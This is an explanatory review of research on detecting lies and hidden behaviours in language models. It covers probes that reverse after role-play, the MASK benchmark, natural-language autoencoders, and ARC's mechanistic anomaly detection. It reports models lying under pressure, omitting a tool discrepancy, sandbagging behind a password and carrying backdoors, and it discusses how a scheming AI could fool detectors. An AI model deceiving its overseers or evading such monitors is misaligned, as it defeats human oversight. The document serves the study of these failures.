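Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with absurd answers, one of which placed the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. Before this prompt, the direction cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers to new questions. By the end of the prompt, the non-factual answers scored higher than the factual ones. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way.

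Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had learned which answer the model is supposed to give, because in ordinary chat the expected answer is nearly always the factual one. Jayabahu found the same ambiguity in the secret-bit game, where the bit stayed readable even when a probe fitted on honest trials ranked it backwards. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the direction with opposite-day versions of the questions included in the training set, still labelled by the real facts, so that it had to favour the factual answer whether or not the prompt had reversed the model's behaviour.

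#### Two longer conversations

They then replayed two conversations to the model as though it had taken part in them, and tested the refitted direction after each. In one, which comes from an earlier paper, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The test questions covered general facts and the topic of the conversation. One question, for example, was whether the model has qualia (subjective conscious experiences).

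The margin stayed roughly the same on general facts, but on the topic under discussion it became negative in both conversations, so the refitted direction now ranked the non-factual answers higher. The result was similar when Gemma had the consciousness conversation itself, and it mostly held in the later layers. The table shows how often Gemma's own answers were factual.

| Questions | No earlier conversation | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
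|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |

In the two longer conversations, the direction reversed only on the topics where the model's answers had changed. This is close to the worst case for a detector that compares *b* with *s*, because when the model makes a false claim about chakras, the direction now scores the claim as factual and the detector finds no mismatch. The consciousness questions are weaker evidence because people dispute the right answers, which is one reason the researchers included chakras.

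Adding opposite-day examples to the training data teaches the probe to ignore only one kind of reversal. The direction it learns can fit all of those labels and still depend on something else that changes when the model takes on a role.

#### When the reversal is weaker

The effect depends on more than the subject matter. Lampinen and colleagues had the model appear to write a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and the direction barely changed on questions about it. A story about a language model with Gemma's name that becomes conscious caused a larger shift, but one much smaller than the conversations caused.

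In a scripted debate between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the direction swung back and forth as the model took each side. After the chakras conversation, the researchers added a turn in which the model criticised its earlier replies. This moved the margin for chakra questions much of the way back, but not above zero. It also lowered the margin for general facts, which they hadn't expected.

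The reversals were somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, and there was little change in a 4-billion-parameter one, so larger models may be harder to read this way. CCS did worse than the labelled probes. After a long conversation, it often fell below chance even on general facts.

#### Steering at different points in the conversation

To test steering, Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction at the token just before the answer, where it predicts whether the right answer is "Yes". With no earlier conversation, adding this direction made "Yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, adding it made "No" more likely on the chakra questions. On the consciousness questions, it had about the same effect in both contexts. Someone who tested only in an empty context, or only on the consciousness questions, would have missed the reversal.

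### What changed?

At least three things could have changed: the model's belief, the role it is playing, or the meaning of the direction. Each has different consequences for a lie detector.

| What changed | Is the false claim a lie? | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| The belief | No, it is an error | The model relies on the claim in other tasks, even after it leaves the role |
| The role | Perhaps not, if it is open role-play | The model stops relying on the claim when it leaves the role, and another probe can still read its usual answer |
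| The direction's meaning | The reading can't tell us | Adding the same direction has different effects on the model's conclusions before and after the conversation |

Lampinen and colleagues favour the second explanation. The debate is their best evidence, since it would be odd for a model's beliefs about consciousness to change every time the speaker changes. The stories also fit this explanation, because they contain similar material without requiring the model to speak as someone who believes it. A lasting change of belief would more easily explain the incomplete recovery after the self-criticism, but the model may instead have only partly left its role.

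The direction can't have reversed its meaning everywhere, since it still worked on general facts in the same conversations, but its meaning could have changed for one topic only. The steering result shows that such a change is possible. However, that result involves a different direction at a different token, so it doesn't show that such a change explains the reversal.

It would be useful to train a probe on many role-playing conversations, with the answers labeled by the real facts, and test it on new conversations with new roles. If it succeeded, the model's usual answer would still be somewhere in the activations, and the original probe would have been reading the wrong feature. But the model might not treat that answer as true. It might only keep a record of the scientific view, much as someone who converts to astrology still knows what astronomers think.

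Indirect tasks could help show whether the model's belief changed. After the chakras conversation, a researcher could ask for a first-aid leaflet and see whether the advice depends on chakras. If the model gives ordinary medical advice, we have good reason to think its belief did not change, or at least not outside the role.

### Asking the same question in a neutral context

Researchers can also estimate *b* without reading activations, by asking the model the same thing when it has no reason to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* does this with 1,500 examples. For each one, the researchers pressure the model to say something false, then ask about the same fact three times in neutral prompts. If the question has only two possible answers, they add two indirect questions. They count a statement as a lie only if it contradicts a consistent answer to the neutral prompts. When the neutral answers disagree,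 they record that the model has no belief.

Among ten models from 2024 and early 2025 that the researchers name, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. The researchers also labelled 150 examples by hand, and their final verdicts matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They then asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, using a prompt meant to remove the pressure. Its reports matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest. This agreement is a useful check, but it isn't independent evidence about the model's internal state, because both measures rely on what the model says when the pressure is off.

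The behavioural method avoids the problem of a direction whose meaning changes, but it works only if the neutral answer is sincere and the pressure didn't change the model's belief. Gemini's persistent claim to be Qwen is probably a case where the pressure did change the belief. The method is also awkward for lies about what an AI agent has just done. A fresh conversation contains no record of a deleted file, for example, so someone has to provide that record without providing the reason to lie about it.

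#### When the model lies in every context

The first assumption can fail, as it does for the model that FAR.AI trained to use the word "incidentally". The model denied having this habit, so a neutral question would have produced the same lie. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, the FAR.AI team argue that reading the model's knowledge is a better approach to such cases. They expect a selective liar to represent the truth it conceals, and they expect ordinary training to have trouble erasing such representations because the model needs them for other tasks.

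This is a strong reason to expect that *b* is somewhere in the network during the most dangerous kinds of deception, but a weaker reason to expect that a fixed direction can be used to read it in every context. The Gemma results count against the second expectation. The FAR.AI team concede that a probe may lose information or pick out the wrong representation, and that nobody yet knows how to be confident that it will work on unfamiliar data.

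Al Zami and colleagues tested the approach in a case where *s* never changes. If every reply is "I do not know the answer", a detector only has to detect whether the model knows the answer. They used 60 questions that the models could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded private details of real places. They inserted the same denials after every question, then subtracted the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones. This gave them a "knowledge direction" computed without any examples of a model choosing to lie.

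On identically worded denials from Liars' Bench, the detector separated lies from honest replies in two models, narrowly did so in a third, and failed in the fourth. It was hardly better than random directions on a Llama model trained to hide information about the user's gender, and failed on the Mistral version. The known and unknowable questions also differed enough in topic and form that a text-only classifier could tell them apart 95% of the time. So even in this simple case, the reading of *b* isn't reliable across models.

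### Putting activations into words

A probe can only detect the property it was trained on. Since at least 2024, researchers have been developing methods that describe activations in ordinary language. These methods might reveal that a model represents its own statement as false, even if no one chose that statement beforehand.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work together. The first, a verbalizer like the one Anthropic used to study Claude Mythos Preview, turns an activation h into a written description. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover h. Training reduces

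‖h − reconstructor(verbalizer(h))‖²

The idea is that if the reconstructor can recover h from a description, the description must contain much of the information in h. The versions Anthropic tested on its Claude models recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool. They referred to deception only at the token where Claude gave the answer, which the researchers take as a sign that it noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. Using a separate method that traces how features affect the output, the researchers also found that Claude had computed 491 in advance and relied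 on that answer more than on the tool's.

#### How far researchers have checked these descriptions

Descriptions often include false details, such as quotations that aren't in the text, and further training didn't make these errors less frequent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more accurate than specific ones, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several tokens. But they could directly check only claims about the text the model had read, not claims about what the model believes.

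The researchers therefore tested whether the descriptions changed when the model's beliefs had probably changed. The descriptions mentioned being in a test more often for test transcripts than for real use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. The researchers also edited descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn the edits into steering vectors. When a prompt rewarded even numbers but the user had asked for an odd number, changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made Claude more likely to give the odd number. So at least some of the descriptions' content affects what the model does.

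A good reconstruction is weak evidence about any single fact. Suppose an activation is h = g + b·u, where *b* is a fact that is equally often 0 or 1, u is the direction that carries it, and g is everything else. If the description leaves out *b*, the reconstructor's best guess for b·u is u/2, which adds a squared error of ‖u‖²/4. If that error is 0.1% of the total variance, training puts little pressure on the verbalizer to mention *b*, especially since reconstructions already miss 20% to 40% of the variance. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) draws a similar distinction between the gist of a text and its specific facts.

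The two copies might also develop a code that only they can decode, but this seems less of a problem in practice. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when an outside model reworded descriptions of 60 conversations, the reconstructions barely got worse, contrary to the experimenters' prediction.

Some verbalizers answer specific questions about an activation, such as whether the model represents Sydney as Australia's capital. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) points out that it is hard to tell whether their answers come from the activation or from their own training. Any verbalizer that can write fluent English has probably learned that the capital is Canberra, so a correct answer doesn't show that the activation contained that information.

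Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests closer to what an investigator would need, using the small open model Qwen3-8B:

- **Knowledge the model doesn't report.** Qwen guessed an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group and a book's period more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text, under almost every wording of the question.
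- **The reason for an error.** They marked the correct option in 30 multiple-choice questions and a wrong option in the next, then asked a judge to tell from a description whether the mark had caused the model's error. Neither longer training nor an improved design made much difference. They cite an earlier finding that such descriptions don't help to predict how a model would respond to an altered prompt.
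- **Silent fabrication.** They gave Qwen clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases in which it made up a result. Some descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records", but scores varied so much between training runs that they didn't use this test to compare designs.

The fabrication test comes closest to comparing what the model represents as true (*b*) with what it says (*s*), and it was the least stable test. Longer training also made some abilities worse, even as reconstruction kept improving. These descriptions can already help suggest what to investigate, but an alarm that relies on a description such as "the model knows this is false" would need much better validation.

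### Deceptions with no mismatch

Even a perfect reading of *b* would miss a model that deceives without stating anything it represents as false. There are several ways to do this:

- **Omission.** A seller describes a car's new tyres and leaves out the oil leak.
- **Misleading truths.** The seller says that a mechanic looked at the car last week, and leaves the buyer to assume that the mechanic found nothing wrong.
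- **Vagueness.** The seller says that "some owners" have had small problems. *The MASK Benchmark* classes statements like this as taking no clear position, so there is no definite *s* to compare.
- **Invention without a belief.** A model makes up a reference without representing whether it exists, so there is no definite *b*.

Claude's report of 491 is a borderline case. It matches the answer Claude had worked out, so a detector that checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong. But the user will probably assume, wrongly, that the tool returned 491.

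These cases may be common when nobody tells a model to lie. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* missed most of the spontaneous deceptions, which misled through omission, euphemism, selective framing or invented detail. That detector was a probe trained on lies, but a comparison of *b* with *s* would have even less evidence of deception to use when every sentence is true.

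The FAR.AI team suggest a way to turn some of these cases into lies. After the model replies, an investigator asks whether it answered as the user would expect if they had all the relevant information, inserts "Yes" as the model's answer, and tests whether the detector flags that "Yes" as a lie. The seller who left out the oil leak would then have made a false statement. It isn't yet clear whether detectors work on inserted answers. The result would also depend on what the seller thinks the buyer would expect to hear. If the seller thinks no reasonable buyer would care about a small leak, the "Yes" is sincere and the detector should not flag it.

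## Can a difference in mechanism be detected without naming the mechanism?

Most of the detectors described so far look for something specific, such as an intention to deceive or a statement that the model represents as false. A detector could instead learn how a model normally produces its answers and flag any answer produced in another way, without anyone having to specify that other way beforehand. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to do theoretical research on AI safety, proposed this in November 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report the knowledge it contains.

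### The diamond in the vault

Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault full of cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will stay where it is. It may also predict the same picture because a robber will leave a fake or tamper with the cameras. The proposed detector works in three steps:

1. Collect trusted cases, in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault.
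2. Find an explanation of how the model arrives at its prediction in these cases. For example, the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms.
3. In each new case, check whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, so the explanation fails.

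Ordinary anomaly detection flags unusual inputs. Mechanistic anomaly detection should flag only inputs that the model handles abnormally, including ones that look ordinary. The explanation of the model's normal behavior doesn't have to make sense to a person, as long as a computer can check whether it applies to a given input.

Christiano hopes that this would also catch deception, even if honest and deceptive answers "involve the same parts of the model". He describes a model with a goal of its own that answers honestly during training because it has to. Its answers vary with its beliefs, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. After release, it starts giving false answers that serve its goal, so its answers now vary with its strategy. The same attention heads might matter in both cases, but a good explanation of the honest answers would not account for the false ones.

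He also suggests testing the idea on more ordinary cases. When a character in a story gets a fact wrong, the model may lack the fact, or it may be predicting that the character doesn't know it or would lie. A working detector would separate the model's errors from role-play, which often can't be done from the text alone.

### One test, two kinds of number

The plan assumes that different mechanisms leave a difference that a computer can find. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano asks whether there is always an efficient way to tell which mechanism produced an output when two clearly different ones could have. His hardest example comes from number theory.

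The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. In one common form, it takes a smaller number a, raises it to the power n − 1, and divides the result by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always 1. Nearly all composite numbers fail for some choice of a, but the rare Carmichael numbers pass for every a that shares no factor with them.

The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Dividing 2^(p−1) by a prime p other than 2 leaves a remainder of 1. For the three factors of 561, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, all of which divide 560. So 2^560 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, 11 or 17, and therefore also when divided by 561. This means 561 passes a test that every odd prime passes, but it does so because of a coincidence among its factors rather than because it is prime.

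The test runs the same computation on both kinds of number. An efficient way to compute 2^560 is to calculate 2^35 and then square the result four times, keeping only the remainder at each step. The table compares the remainders for 561 with those for the prime 41.

| Number | Powers of 2 | Remainders |
|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 2^5, 2^10, 2^20, 2^40 | 32, 40, 1, 1 |
| 561 (composite) | 2^35, 2^70, 2^140, 2^280, 2^560 | 263, 166, 67, 1, 1 |

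For 41, the first 1 comes from squaring 40, which is equivalent to −1 because it is one less than 41. For 561, it comes from squaring 67, since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, even though 67 is not equivalent to 1 or −1. This can't happen with a prime. If x² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by a prime p, then p divides x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1), so it must divide one of the two factors, and x must be equivalent to 1 or −1. But 561 can divide 66 × 68 without dividing either number, because 66 contains its factors 3 and 11 while 68 contains 17.

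So the remainder 67 shows that 561 is composite, although the final output is the same as for a prime. The Rabin–Miller test uses this check. It needs several random starting numbers because a composite number can pass with a single one. For example, 561 passes when the test starts from 50, because 50^35 leaves a remainder of 560 when divided by 561, which is equivalent to −1.

Deception can therefore be detected despite shared machinery when an intermediate state differs in a known way. A detector that only compared 67 with remainders from primes could easily pass it, because 67 is not an unusual remainder. It shows that 561 is composite because its square leaves a remainder of 1. We know this from a theorem about primes, and nobody has a comparable theorem about honest answers.

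#### What Christiano takes from the example

Christiano uses Carmichael numbers mainly as a warning. Suppose people knew no better primality test than the Fermat test and asked an AI system to find a large "prime" with some extra property. If the property is rare among primes and common among composites, the search may well return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a search for plans after which cameras show happy people might return plans that tamper with the cameras, and the system's predictions might give no usable sign of the difference.

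Mathematicians were in much the same position until the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to turn the Fermat test into a stronger one automatically. So training might produce two mechanisms without producing a way to tell them apart, even if such a way exists.

Since better tests exist, primes aren't a counterexample to the claim that distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable. Christiano had no counterexample when he wrote, but he put the chance at only about 20% that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. The claim would cover every possible computation, so failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence for it. Counterexamples are also hard to look for while nobody can say exactly what makes two mechanisms distinct.

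He leaves open a way out that seems more promising for detecting lies than for detecting camera tampering. The Fermat test gives no sign of representing whether a number is prime, and a predictor that resembled it might not represent whether anyone had tampered with the cameras. A model that lies does, by definition, represent the truth, although a detector might still fail to find that representation.

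#### A version with proofs

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, modelled part of the problem as a game about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a secret trigger. An attacker chooses a function and then receives a randomly chosen input to use as the trigger. The attacker must change the function's output on the trigger while changing it on at most a small fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

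A defender with unlimited computing power can predict the function's answer on a given input from its answers on other inputs. The defender repeats this prediction, takes a majority vote, and raises an alarm if the actual answer differs. The chance of a mistake grows in proportion to dε, where *d* (the VC dimension) measures the flexibility of the function's class. An efficient defence also exists for every efficiently learnable class of functions.

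If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient defence works for all circuits of practical size, because an attacker can scramble the altered function. This rules out an efficient method that is guaranteed to work on every possible network. Real models may be easier to check, since ordinary training doesn't scramble a network on purpose.

### Tests on "quirky" models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to use two different methods for the same questions. The models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and follow a faulty rule when it contains Bob. In the addition task, a model given a Bob prompt accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. A detector fitted only to easy questions with Alice prompts could distinguish hard questions with Bob prompts from those with Alice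 prompts, with an average AUROC of up to 0.95.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, noticed that this detector might only be detecting the absence of the word "Alice". They used 16 names for characters who answer like Alice and 16 for characters who answer like Bob. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with other names. On Mistral 7B, the extra names made detection worse or no better on all but one task.

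Each detector combined a set of measurements with a rule for scoring how unusual they were. The measurements included:

- activations in the residual stream;
- the estimated effect on the answer of altering each attention head;
- the estimated effect of such changes on a probe that predicts the answer;
- sparse autoencoder features.

A common scoring rule was the Mahalanobis distance,

√[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

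where h is the new activation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the trusted ones. It gives a high score to an activation that departs from the average in a direction where trusted activations hardly vary. Another rule, the local outlier factor, measures how isolated the activation is compared with its nearest trusted neighbours.

The table gives the average AUROC across detectors for eight of the ten tasks.

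| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Whether a city has more than 30,000 people | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Whether a city is in the northern hemisphere | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Whether a review is positive | 0.49 | 0.53 |

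Detection worked well on arithmetic and poorly on most other tasks, especially in Llama, the more capable model. The best detectors fitted only to trusted data averaged 0.85 across tasks on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Access to unlabelled test data raised the best results to 0.94 and 0.79. No detector was effective for every model and task.

Part of the explanation is that Llama didn't learn to answer differently for the two kinds of character on three of the non-arithmetic tasks, so there was little to detect. It did learn to do this on the population and review questions, but detection was poor there too. Another problem with the science questions was that "true" was the right answer to over 99% of the easy ones and "false" to over 99% of the hard ones.

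Trying more detectors of the same kind probably wouldn't help much. When applied to activations, the two scoring rules above gave results that correlated at 0.97 across tasks and layers. Detectors worked well only where the average activations for the two kinds of character were clearly separated. Measuring the effects of attention heads gave somewhat different results (a correlation of 0.60), but simply combining these with activations did not improve detection.

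Even the good scores may not reflect a difference in mechanism. Mistral failed to learn Bob's faulty rule for modular addition, but detectors still averaged 0.88 on that task. They were probably detecting that the model had learned which names belong together, even though it didn't act on this. Detectors also did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer as on those where they differ, which we would expect whether they were detecting mechanisms or names.

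### Two newer methods

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a second model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then give both models new prompts and add up the differences between their activations across layers. Since ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain a secret trigger, the second model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one, and the two models' activations diverge when the trigger appears.

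On a model that deliberately does badly on tests unless it sees a password, prompts that elicited the hidden behaviour scored about 26 standard deviations above ordinary ones. The gap was about 15 on a copy of the "sleeper agents" set-up. The method also reacts to prompts near the trigger, which gives an investigator some idea of what the trigger is. Haselhorst and colleagues tried to hide one model's backdoor by training the model to keep its activations close to a clean model's, but the backdoor then worked only 13% to 48% of the time.

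Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how each change affects its answers, rather than comparing activations. If a new answer depends on the same mechanism as the trusted ones, changes that disrupt the trusted answers should tend to disrupt it too. The method flags the new answer if the correlation between these effects is low. On backdoored language models, it achieved AUROCs of at least 0.98, even when attackers had disguised the activations.

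Keenan and colleagues explain this success by arguing that a hidden mechanism has to rely on weights that hardly affect normal answers, or ordinary testing would reveal it. That fits a backdoor added to a finished model. But if a lie depends on the same weights as honest answers, changing those weights will disrupt both, so the correlation may stay high and the method might fail. Backdoors are a convenient substitute for deception because researchers know exactly when they are active, but they may share much less machinery with honest behaviour than real lies do.

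### New contexts that are honest

A model can do something for a new reason without doing anything wrong. In ARC's original proposal, Christiano considers a diamond vault that nobody tries to rob in the trusted cases. If a robber later appears and an AI system stops the theft with a clever defence, the diamond stays on camera for a reason that was absent from those cases. The detector may flag this just as it would flag tampering.

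Rare reasons cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose the diamond appears on camera in the trusted cases because nobody touched it (95%), because a guard moved it and put it back (4.9%), or because a spare camera took over after a power cut (0.1%). The developers can't rule out bad reasons in the trusted cases, but they believe these account for no more than 0.5%. Under Christiano's proposed rule, any set of reasons that covers at least 99.5% of the cases might be the complete set of good ones. The first two reasons cover 99.9%, so the detector has to treat the spare camera as suspect.

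For a language model, a new honest context might be an unfamiliar role or a long conversation on an odd subject, and representations can shift in such contexts without any deception. Suppose a detector flags 1% of honest answers in familiar contexts and 60% in new ones. If only 5% of honest answers come from new contexts, it flags

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60% = 3.95%

of all honest answers, and about three-quarters of these false alarms come from the new contexts. A test that used only familiar contexts would miss them.

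As a remedy, Christiano suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If a clever defence keeps the diamond safe, the diamond's safety explains both the camera image and the weight on the plate. A robber has to fool the camera and the plate separately, so the detector could check whether both readings have the diamond's safety as their common cause. This check seems harder to apply to lies, because a careful liar can derive a series of consistent answers from one invented story, which would then be their common cause.

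### Deception that looks normal

A detector can also fail in the opposite way, when a deceptive answer gives it nothing unusual to find. *TMT* (2026), which studies backdoors in models that control robots, points out that a hijacked robot can make movements that each look plausible while it pursues the wrong goal. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. If the hidden computation also runs on ordinary prompts, their second model will learn it and the difference will disappear.

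A language model's ordinary work includes writing dialogue for liars, bluffing in games and being tactful. If developers leave examples of this work out of the trusted data, the detector may raise an alarm whenever someone asks for a story. If they include them, the detector may learn that it is normal for the model to say something it represents as false. Adding more trusted data can therefore reduce false alarms while causing the detector to miss more deception.

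It is also unclear how much detail a "reason" should include. A former ARC researcher has argued that a model which always does whatever helps it gain power is acting for its usual reason when it betrays its developers. A more detailed description might include the model's belief that it can now succeed, and a detector could detect that this belief is new. But at that level of detail, it may also flag many harmless changes. The same researcher doubts that there has to be a level that avoids both problems, and adds that a scheming model may already have done small subversive things in the trusted data.

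### How ARC sees the idea now

Mechanistic anomaly detection is no longer central to ARC's work. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which a current ARC researcher wrote in a personal capacity, describes it as an optional part of the agenda that is mostly on hold. Nobody has turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the researcher can't explain how it would work, although many colleagues remain optimistic. The lack of a conjecture is a more basic problem than the mixed results on quirky models, because it leaves unclear what a successful detector would have to compute.

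Christiano has since returned to lead ARC. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he says that the main obstacle is finding explanations of neural networks at all, which ARC can't yet do to its own standard even for the simplest networks. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

ARC now mainly hopes to use explanations to estimate how a model will behave. In the discussion below Christiano's post, a reader asks how this would reveal that a chess program had decided to play badly. According to the reply, the estimator would give a lower probability of winning in the games where the program isn't trying, because a good explanation has to capture whatever makes the program win. It would do this without ever reporting that the program isn't trying.

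An estimator of this kind could in principle detect a change in mechanism without naming it, as long as someone asks about an outcome the change affects. For an attempted takeover, the suggested question is how likely an investigation would be to find something badly wrong. By the reply's own account, this fails if the AI system can arrange for the investigation to find nothing. Detecting such an arrangement would require asking what caused the reassuring evidence, which is the problem the diamond example was meant to solve.
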